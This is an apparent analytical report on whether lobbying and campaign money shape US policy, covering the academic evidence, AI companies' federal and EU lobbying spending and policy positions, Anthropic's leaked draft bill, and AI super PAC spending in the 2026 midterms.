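Most research on money in Congress has looked at votes. Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 papers that tested whether contributions from political action committees changed how members voted. In three out of four instances, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. Many of the studies were weak and could have overstated or understated the effect. Donors give to legislators who already agree with them, which makes money look more powerful than it is. They may also give to undecided legislators or reward a vote after it happens, which makes the effect of contributions harder to measure.

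To show how much the method matters, Ansolabehere and colleagues analyzed the ratings that the US Chamber of Commerce gave House members from 1978 to 1994. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate political action committees was associated with a change of at most 2 points on the Chamber's 100-point scale, while a change in the party holding the seat was associated with a change of more than 30. When they looked only at how each legislator's rating changed over time, the effect of money disappeared.

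They allowed that a market for votes might exist in "certain policy niches", and the surveyed papers offer some support for this. Thomas Stratmann found the predicted effect in 8 of 10 tests on farm legislation, which one industry cares about a lot and most voters don't. A broader study by Janet Grenzke found it in 6 of 100 tests. But another farm study found it in 4 of 14, so the pattern is uncertain.

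Studies of votes can also miss much of lobbying's influence. More than 70% of the policies in Kang's data never reached the floor of either chamber. Even when there is a vote, a legislator can please a donor by voting for a cause but doing less to promote it. One lobbyist told the political scientists Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and their colleagues that an ally in Congress voted as the lobbyist wished but would not press others to do the same, because he was trying to raise money from business, particularly the technology industry. This is one frustrated lobbyist's interpretation of someone else's motives, but a study of voting records could not have detected the ally's reluctance to press others.

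### Does the richer side win?

The interview comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2008), the broadest study of lobbying in Washington. To avoid studying only famous fights, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues drew a random sample of organizations from lobbying reports, weighted toward the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last issue he or she had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified 214 competing sides, and followed each issue for about four years.

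The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47%. Neither figure is reliably different from 50%. In the book's synopsis, Baumgartner and colleagues report that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. But the lobbying-spending comparison covers only 64 issues, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. A real advantage for the richer side, such as winning perhaps 60% of the time, could easily go undetected.

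The result also depends on how coalitions form. Rich and poor groups often lobby on the same side and get the same outcome, so a company's wealth is a poor predictor of its success, even if its money helped the whole side. Wealthy groups also provoke other wealthy groups into opposing them. And each fight starts from existing policy, which may already favor the winners of earlier fights.

Existing policy had a large advantage. After four years, nothing had changed on about six in ten issues. Lobbyists defending existing policy on those issues succeeded, so the synopsis's description of them as failed lobbying campaigns is true only for those who wanted change. The Progressive Policy Institute raised a different objection, that a 40% success rate is remarkably high in a city where it is hard to get anything done.

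Kang's data suggest that a failed proposal seldom becomes law later. Of the 493 policies that Congress did not enact in 2007 and 2008, only two became law in the next four years. Both aimed to prevent oil spills. Only opponents had lobbied on them the first time, but Congress passed them after the heavily publicized Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010.

Business does not always face organized opponents. When it did on the 98 issues, citizen groups succeeded just as often, according to a summary on the political science site Good Authority. But an earlier study of lobbying reports by Baumgartner and Leech found that the busiest 5% of issues drew more than 45% of the lobbying, while the half with the least activity drew less than 3%. A company lobbying on one of those less active issues may face no opposition.

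Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) covered 1,779 proposed policy changes on which pollsters had questioned the public between 1981 and 2002. It compared what middle-income people, affluent people and powerful interest groups wanted with what the government did within four years. When the analysis included all three sets of preferences, affluent people and interest groups had substantial influence, and middle-income people had almost none.

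Critics have mostly attacked Gilens and Page's comparison between the affluent and the middle class. The two groups usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes the government is following. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that the two groups disagreed on only about a tenth of the proposals. On those, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir also argued that Gilens and Page's model explains very little of the variation in what the government does. Gilens and Page can reply that people have no power of their own if they get what they want because richer people want it too. That is a fair point about democracy, but it doesn't show that the rich usually win.

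These criticisms mostly don't affect the result on interest groups, which seems to conflict with the finding on the 98 issues. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests a way to reconcile the two. Gilens measured the positions of a small number of established groups, while Baumgartner and colleagues added up the resources of everyone on each side. A few prominent groups could matter a great deal even if total spending did not. This is plausible, but those groups may also be prominent because they are good at choosing issues on which they can win. A companion piece, *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), draws on histories of policy change, in which historians credit interest groups nearly as often as legislators and administrators. Public opinion has a smaller direct role in those histories, though historians may notice a lobbyist's meeting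 more easily than a legislator's unspoken worry about voters.

### Influence on agency rules

Early research on agency rules found little sign that business comments had disproportionate influence. Susan Webb Yackee and her coauthors reached a different conclusion in work that includes Yackee and Yackee (2006). Tran and colleagues summarize this work as showing that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, influence the final rule more than others do.

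A company may ask for something the agency was already inclined to do, so a final rule that matches the company's request doesn't prove influence. Later studies that used software to compare large numbers of comments with final rules found weak associations at best.

Similarly, Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups, so a long and respectful answer to an industry association does not mean that the agency did what the association asked.

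Love's figure is consistent with the work on business influence. A third of the citations did accompany a change, and one altered definition can be worth more to a company than ten rejected requests. Counting citations also misses any influence companies had before the agency published its proposal. Regulators do seem to value the evidence that businesses can best afford to supply. In a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Tran and colleagues have direct data on whether businesses supply more of such evidence when the subject is AI.

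### How far do these results apply to AI?

The best-supported pattern is that lobbying works better for blocking change than for achieving it. Meng and Rode found this in lobbying over a climate bill, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that existing policy was hard to change across 98 issues. Kang's main estimates also support it, though they depend on her choice of equation. This pattern puts AI companies at a disadvantage when they ask Congress to override state laws, because they need a bill to pass.

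Many political scientists also expect lobbying to matter more on obscure or technical questions, where few voters or rival groups are watching. Some of the farm votes and the research on agency comments fit that expectation. Kang's results fit it less well, since her sample was full of obscure provisions and the effects were tiny. The largest estimate also fits poorly, since it comes from a bill that was constantly in the news. Lobbyists may affect a technical provision most during drafting, a stage Kang's method leaves out. A company could therefore have much more influence over how a bill defines "frontier model" than over whether the bill passes, but none of these studies tested this.

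All of this evidence comes from the US federal government, and most of it predates super PACs. We can infer little from it about state legislatures with small staffs, or about Brussels. Energy companies were also lobbying a Congress that had dealt with oil and coal for generations. Legislators writing AI rules have less experience with which to check what a company tells them, which could make lobbying more effective. But AI attracts a great deal of public attention, and rival companies and advocacy groups may contest proposals that would have passed unnoticed in another industry.

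The same calculation of lobbying returns applies to AI companies, because it depends only on how much money is at stake. If a company has $100 billion at stake in a rule, changing the rule's chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points is worth $50 million to it. The company could rationally spend tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying even if that barely changed the rule's chances.

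## What do AI companies spend on lobbying, and what do they ask for?

US law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report every quarter roughly how much they spent and which subjects they raised. AI developers are new to lobbying. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $280,000 in 2023 and $720,000 in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the company spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026.

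### Federal spending by company

The table shows federal lobbying in millions of dollars, mostly from the companies' own reports. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24.4 | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | – | 17.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 | below 5.9 |
| Alphabet (Google) | – | 13.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 | below 5.9 |
| Microsoft | – | 9.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 | below 5.9 |
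| Nvidia | 0.6 | 5.0 | – | 1.3 | above 1.9 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | above 1.2 |
| Anthropic | 0.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | above 2.0 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | – | 2.7 (January–September) | – | – | – |

Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company in any industry, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Spending grew fastest at other companies. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, increased its spending nearly eightfold that year, and OpenAI increased its spending by about 70%, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. The 2024 figures in the table are derived from those growth rates. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, doubled its quarterly spending from $650,000 to $1.3 million between the first and third quarters of 2025.

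The first-quarter figures for 2026 come mainly from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the second-quarter figures from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta again led the large technology companies in the third quarter, for which companies filed reports in October, with $5.9 million. The Albanian news site 24 Orë reports in *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a record that quarter and together spent almost $6 million. For these three, the table gives the previous best quarter as a minimum, since each company's third-quarter spending exceeded it.

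Published totals often disagree. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, counted about $7.5 million for the same three companies in the same quarter. Double counting may be one reason. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that outside lobbying firms file their own reports, but a company's total should already include what it paid them, so adding the two counts those fees twice. CBS News put Nvidia's lobbying at $10.5 million, but Pritchard, in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (2026), could not trace $3.7 million of that to any filing. Nvidia itself reported $4.97 million for 2025.

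Most of the recent growth comes from companies that used to spend very little. Google and Microsoft spent about as much in the first half of 2026 as in earlier years, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The political reform group Issue One reports in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) that combined spending by 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations rose 10% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, to $41.8 million. That growth is not unusual for Washington, where all federal lobbying grew 15.9% in 2025, according to LegiList's data. OpenAI and Anthropic are catching up with established lobbies but remain well behind. Together they spent $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026, while the eight largest defense contractors spent $19.68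 million.

Issue One counted 324 lobbyists paid by six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) in that quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress. Alphabet paid for 111 of the 324, and 31 worked at outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

Many businesses that do not develop AI also lobby on it. Longterm Wiki, using OpenSecrets data, reports that 648 companies lobbied on AI in 2024, up 41% from 458 in 2023. Lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That is nearly 5% of the $2.8 billion in fees that all lobbying firms reported. But firms report one fee per client for all the subjects they cover, so the $130 million probably includes payment for other work.

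### Spending in Brussels

Amazon and Meta each spend close to €10 million a year on lobbying the EU, Apple €8 million, Microsoft €7 million and Google €4.5 million. These figures come from a Financial Times analysis described in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026). They include lobbying on competition, content and privacy law as well as AI.

Kitson also reports that the Dutch publication Emerce counted companies' meetings with the European Commission from 2025 to September 2026. American companies had 5.5 meetings per registered company, compared with 2.4 for European companies. The ratio falls to 1.6 when American groups registered at a European address are left out. OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic were among the American companies with the most meetings, although they are much newer to Brussels than Microsoft or Apple.

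Kitson concludes that American technology companies have more influence than European ones, but budgets and meetings measure only effort and access. Nor are budgets and meetings closely related. Google spent less than half as much as Amazon, yet both had more meetings with EU officials than any European company.

### How small are these sums?

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 47% more than in the second, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. Second-quarter revenue was therefore about $11.6 billion. The $1.97 million that Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in that quarter comes to

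1.97 million / 11.6 billion ≈ 0.02%,

or about $1 for every $5,900 of revenue. Because revenue had grown by about 144% from the first quarter while lobbying grew by 26%, the share had fallen by almost half, from about 0.03%, even as the company set a spending record.

The larger companies spend even less relative to their size. Meta's lobbying budget was the largest in the industry, but it came to about 0.013% of the company's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. Nvidia spent around 0.002% of its revenue on lobbying.

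Any of these companies could increase its lobbying budget tenfold without investors noticing, so money does not limit their lobbying. A company that faces weak opposition may not need to spend more, so spending a low share of revenue on lobbying is not evidence of low influence.

In July 2025, Axios (2025) observed that Nvidia was winning major victories in Washington while spending less on lobbying than its peers. It had spent $620,000 in the previous quarter. That same month, the government said it would again allow Nvidia to sell its H20 chip in China, shortly after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that Nvidia tripled its lobbying spending to $1.9 million in the following quarter. That increase came after the decision, so it can't have caused it. Huang's personal access may have helped,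 or the administration may have reached its own view of the chip trade.

### What do the federal reports leave out?

A lobbying report lists subjects, bills and the agencies a company contacted. It does not have to include the company's position, the name of each official it met or the amount it spent on each subject. Executives who spend less than a fifth of their working time lobbying for a company generally don't have to register as lobbyists, so a chief executive's visit to the White House may not appear in these reports.

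The lack of a spending breakdown by issue matters most for the biggest spenders. Meta's reports cover children's online safety, privacy, encryption and copyright along with AI. Microsoft also lobbies on tax, trade and software patents, and Andreessen Horowitz on digital assets. Nobody outside Meta can work out how much of its $26.3 million went to lobbying on AI regulation.

OpenAI and Anthropic lobby mostly on AI, but much of this lobbying has little to do with safety rules. In early 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable military uses of its models, and its lobbyists raised defense purchasing and "acceptable use policy" with lawmakers. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, and its models went offline while it negotiated. Some of Anthropic's record spending was probably meant to protect its business from government decisions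 already under way, although it also lobbied on AI safety standards in the same months.

Federal reports also leave out lobbying in the states, which have passed most of the binding AI laws in the United States. Each state has its own disclosure rules, so there is no national total. State campaign records also show donations. Anthropic employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and political committees while lawmakers there considered new AI safety rules, according to *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026). The employees gave as individuals and may not share the company's aims.

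Trade associations file their own lobbying reports. The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, and the technology association TechNet spent $440,000 in the second quarter. These reports do not show which members wanted a position or who paid for the work on it, so a company that would rather not oppose a bill under its own name can let an association oppose it.

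Grants to think tanks and universities, advertising aimed at the public, and election spending mostly fall outside the legal definition of lobbying. By July 2026 the AI industry had committed at least $265 million through super PACs, according to Quartz (2026). That is more than three times what the companies in the first seven rows of the table together spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

### What do the companies ask for?

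Lobbying reports omit companies' positions, so the best evidence of what companies want is their testimony, letters and formal submissions. But these documents are public, and companies may ask for something different in private.

Some companies have reversed their positions on licensing, under which a developer would need government permission to build or release a powerful model. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licenses. Microsoft supported licensing the same month in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Two years later, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman about a "heavy-handed" system of prior approval, and Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". Cruz's wording invited that answer, but it is still hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier proposal. OpenAI's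 leaders returned partway to their earlier position in November 2026, when they proposed that AI companies agree on limits to AI capability. The federal government currently relies on a voluntary arrangement. Quartz reports that President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government 30 days to review models before release, which Representative Don Beyer of Virginia called insufficient.

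Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, opposed licensing from the start, arguing in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that it would create a cartel of large AI companies protected from competition. His firm wants the government to punish harmful uses of AI but not regulate its development.

That position would also place most liability on the people and businesses that use a model. Google made a similar case in its March 2025 submission to the White House, arguing that a developer often can't see or control what its customers do with a model. Anthropic, by contrast, asked for developers to be held responsible for catastrophes in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. It wanted courts to count the quality of a company's safety plan for or against it, and it asked legislators to drop penalties that could apply before any harm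 had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill.

Other industries lobby for more liability. In 2025, Disney and trade groups for the film and recording industries lobbied on a bill that would make companies liable for hosting unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. Unlike the scattered public, they are large organizations with a direct financial interest in stopping such copies.

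AI companies support disclosure rules more than other kinds of regulation. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) called for a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, and the company endorsed California's SB 53 later that year. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. But after SB 53 became law, a Meta spokesperson called it "a positive step". Andreessen Horowitz also included a national transparency standard in its December 2025 proposals for federal legislation. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz oppose most binding duties on developers but accept some disclosure, particularly if a single national rule would replace state rules.

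Nearly all of these companies say they want a national standard, but they disagree about what should happen before Congress passes one. In March 2025, Google asked for federal preemption of state AI laws, and OpenAI asked for relief from state AI bills in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. OpenAI's proposal would have removed state duties without replacing them with binding federal ones. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "far too blunt" in The New York Times and argued that a federal transparency standard should come first.

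Export controls on advanced chips divide the industry most openly. Anthropic wants stricter controls and better enforcement, to slow AI development in China. Nvidia, which loses sales under such controls, accused Anthropic in May 2025 of telling "tall tales" about chip smuggling. Both companies and the chipmaker AMD have lobbied on these rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft had backed a bill that would require American chipmakers to serve American buyers before foreign ones. Both buy many of Nvidia's chips, so the bill would have helped them get supplies.

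The companies' positions mostly fit their businesses. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that would find compliance expensive. Meta has released models for anyone to download, so it would struggle to meet a duty to control how they are later used. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may value a reputation for safety. The companies may still be sincere, since people who believe in a policy may also choose a business that fits it.

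The disagreements also mean that total AI lobbying does not measure pressure against regulation. POGO notes that some of the companies favor more oversight, and *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had given $40 million to a super PAC that supports AI regulation. POGO also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is an overstatement.

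### Is support for regulation itself an attempt at capture?

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears of advanced AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

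Andreessen had made the general argument, which is essentially Stigler's, in 2023, using an old comparison to the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported it because it let them sell illegal liquor at high prices. In his view, some people who warn about AI are sincere, and some chief executives hope to profit from the resulting rules.

Amodei replied a week after Sacks's post, pointing out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would not burden startups. He also wrote that damaging startups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers. He added that the company had long preferred a uniform federal standard to a patchwork of state laws and agreed with the administration on much else, including most of its AI Action Plan.

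The revenue threshold is a good answer to the specific charge about startups. It is a weaker answer to the broader suspicion, because a startup that grows past $500 million in revenue must comply just as it becomes a serious competitor. Amodei's point about customers also applies only to startups that buy Anthropic's models, not to those that want to replace them. Still, publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents costs little for a company of that size, so SB 53 is a weak barrier to entry. A licensing system, which OpenAI and Microsoft proposed in 2023, would be a much stronger one.

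Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence of its motives either way, because the company already published a safety framework. Positions that hurt a company's business are better evidence. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control, and its dispute with the Pentagon put government business at risk. These choices are hard to explain as a bid for quick profit, though they may strengthen a reputation that is profitable later.

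The accusation continued in September 2026, when Earle reported that some members of Congress saw Anthropic's safety campaign as a disguised attempt to shut out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation because it "hinders your competitors". He may be right about the incentive, but to show regulatory capture, critics would have to identify a provision that Anthropic obtained and show that it burdens competitors more than Anthropic and does too little for safety to justify the burden.

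### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The strongest criticism came from safety advocates, who called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The draft would not require organizations that evaluate AI models to have a license. Licensing would let the government set standards for evaluators and remove bad ones. Without it, a developer that could choose its own evaluator might look for a lenient one, as companies have sometimes done with auditors and credit-rating agencies. One argument against licensing is that the field is young, and an early licensing system could exclude capable new groups.

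The draft would also require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. That would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, which Anthropic had reason to fear after the Commerce Department's action in June. But it would put the burden of proof on the government, which usually knows less about a model than the developer does. "Imminent" is also a demanding standard. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but there was no sign that anyone was trying to use it that way, the government might be able to prove the danger but not that harm was near.

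These provisions complicate the claim that Anthropic wants heavy regulation to crush its competitors. A company with that aim would have more reason to ask for mandatory licenses and broad powers to block models. The draft fits better with a company that wants binding rules but also limits on the government's power over its products. The duties in the draft could still favor Anthropic if the company already meets them.

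The draft was also an example of the help for legislators that Hall and Deardorff describe. Anthropic's lobbying reports could show that it had discussed AI legislation, but would not have included the wording it proposed.

Advocates also objected that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said the bill's wording on this point was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. A narrow clause might replace only state rules that duplicate the federal ones, while a broad clause could also remove stricter state duties that Congress had not replaced.

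## Did AI money change the 2026 US elections?

AI executives, investors and companies spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 midterm elections, which covered the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state offices. Most of the candidates they supported in primaries won, though many would probably have won anyway. Most of their candidates in close November races lost. It is harder to tell whether the spending made legislators, including those nobody attacked, more cautious about regulating AI.

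### The strategy crypto companies used first

Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* reported in February 2026 that AI donors were trying to repeat the cryptocurrency industry's success in the 2024 elections. Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, had raised a very large sum, spent heavily against a few critics, and given smaller amounts to allies in both parties, many of whom were almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) says Fairshake took credit almost immediately when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. The head of the crypto exchange Coinbase said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

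Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital coins whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) presents the law as a result of Fairshake's spending, which it puts at $200 million. But Republicans won control of Congress and the White House in the same election, and they might have passed the law anyway.

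A super PAC that attacks a few critics can influence many more. Suppose an attack lowers a legislator's chance of reelection by 20 percentage points, and the fund can afford to attack one critic in ten. If legislators can't tell which critics will be attacked, each can expect sponsoring a bill the industry dislikes to lower their chance of reelection by two points on average. A legislator who cares only mildly about the bill may drop it. If the threat works well enough, the industry doesn't have to pay for any attacks.

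### Two networks with different aims

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It has a separate arm for each party.

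By April 2026, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). But Tech Influence Watch, a campaign finance tracker run by the researcher Molly White, showed only $75.1 million in contributions by July. The larger figure may include pledges.

Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without an adequate federal replacement. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the network. It includes a nonprofit, Public First Action, and several super PACs. In June 2026, the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million.

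Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The nonprofit cannot use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office, according to Anthropic (2026). Earle is therefore mistaken in describing the $40 million as a gift to a super PAC. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

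The restriction on the first gift became public only in April. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* says Anthropic disclosed it after the publication asked about a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Many news outlets had assumed the money would pay for campaign ads. Transformer argues that this mistake probably helped Public First by making it look like a match for Leading the Future without having to spend the money.

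Anthropic's gifts may also have helped with elections indirectly. Tax rules don't let a nonprofit like Public First Action make campaigning its main activity, and lawyers have usually taken this to mean that campaigning must be less than half of its spending. The more the group spends on public education, the more of its other donors' money it can legally spend on campaigns.

The two networks disagree less about policy than their attacks on each other suggest. Both support some rules, including protections for children online. Leading the Future says it supports New York's RAISE Act in its final form, and Carson told CNBC that preempting state laws would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law. They differ mostly over how much Congress should require before it overrides state laws.

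### Meta's money in state races

Meta concentrated its spending on state elections. Its super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates, including in California, Illinois and Texas, according to New York Times reporting described in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). Meta and Google also created California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for the state's legislative races. By August, more than $20 million in AI money had reached state races nationwide, most of it from Meta and Google.

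State legislative races are usually much cheaper than races for Congress, and fewer reporters cover them, so the same sum could have more influence there. Voters also may not realize that AI is the reason for the spending. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, collected more than 175 ads from AI super PACs in federal and state races and found that most did not discuss AI.

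Ads in races for Congress often avoided the subject too. Before the March primary in Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, ran an ad that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China", as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Gober's victory is therefore weak evidence of what voters in his district think of AI regulation.

### The fight over Alex Bores

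The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary was likely to decide its representative. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former Palantir employee who had helped write the RAISE Act. Leading the Future supported the act after Governor Kathy Hochul had it weakened, but still opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. An early ad warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

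Groups that favor regulation responded with even more money. Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent $13 million supporting Bores. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, started the super PAC You Can Push Back, which added $3.3 million.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on new data centers. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). He had been expected to win, and former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him.

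Published totals for AI spending on Bores's New York House primary range from under $10 million to more than $29 million, partly because they cover spending up to different dates. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $9.67 million in early June. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that by June 17, Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Bores, and groups with some Anthropic funding had spent more than $10 million for him.

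The later totals differ mainly in which groups they count. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives $21.3 million for the two networks alone, which fits with about $8 million from Leading the Future and $13 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC. Stan gives more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him, or roughly $23 million. Both articles appeared months after the primary, so timing can't explain the gap. The two differ on spending for Bores, where Stan may include an allied group that Sledge leaves out. Rogelberg's $27 million adds more of the groups that supported Bores, and the $29 million in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) covers all AI and technology groups.

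Leading the Future defeated Bores, whom it had attacked, but the seat went to Lasher, who has similar views on AI. The policy analyst Dean Ball suggested that Lasher could be even worse for the industry because of the data center moratorium, according to Encode AI, a group that favors AI safety rules. Leading the Future did not mention Bores in its election-night statement.

### What happened in November?

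AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle. That total excludes state races and unspent money, which helps explain why it is far below the $265 million the industry had committed by July.

Most of the money went into primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers. The network may also have been saving money for later fights, or trying to avoid angering whichever party won.

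Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In August, Axios' *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff* (2026) had called Graham a heavy favorite and noted that no Democrat had won a Senate election there since 1998. Leading the Future probably expected her to win.

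Other races went badly for several kinds of AI money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, describes the results known the morning after the election:

| Race | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | The same group spent $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
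| Alabama District 2 | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques won the primary but lost in November |
| North Carolina District 1 | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation, later spent $612,000 against her | Buckhout won the primary but lost in November |
| Colorado District 8 | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

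White also calculated that crypto and AI super PACs together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a known result. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But crypto groups spent more than $64 million of that $74.7 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, so these totals are much better evidence about crypto's influence than about AI's.

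Democrats won control of Congress, and Republicans lost many close races whether or not AI groups had supported them. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally of the closest races. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* that wealthy donors with no particular interest in AI also did badly. The losses are therefore weak evidence that voters were punishing candidates for taking AI money.

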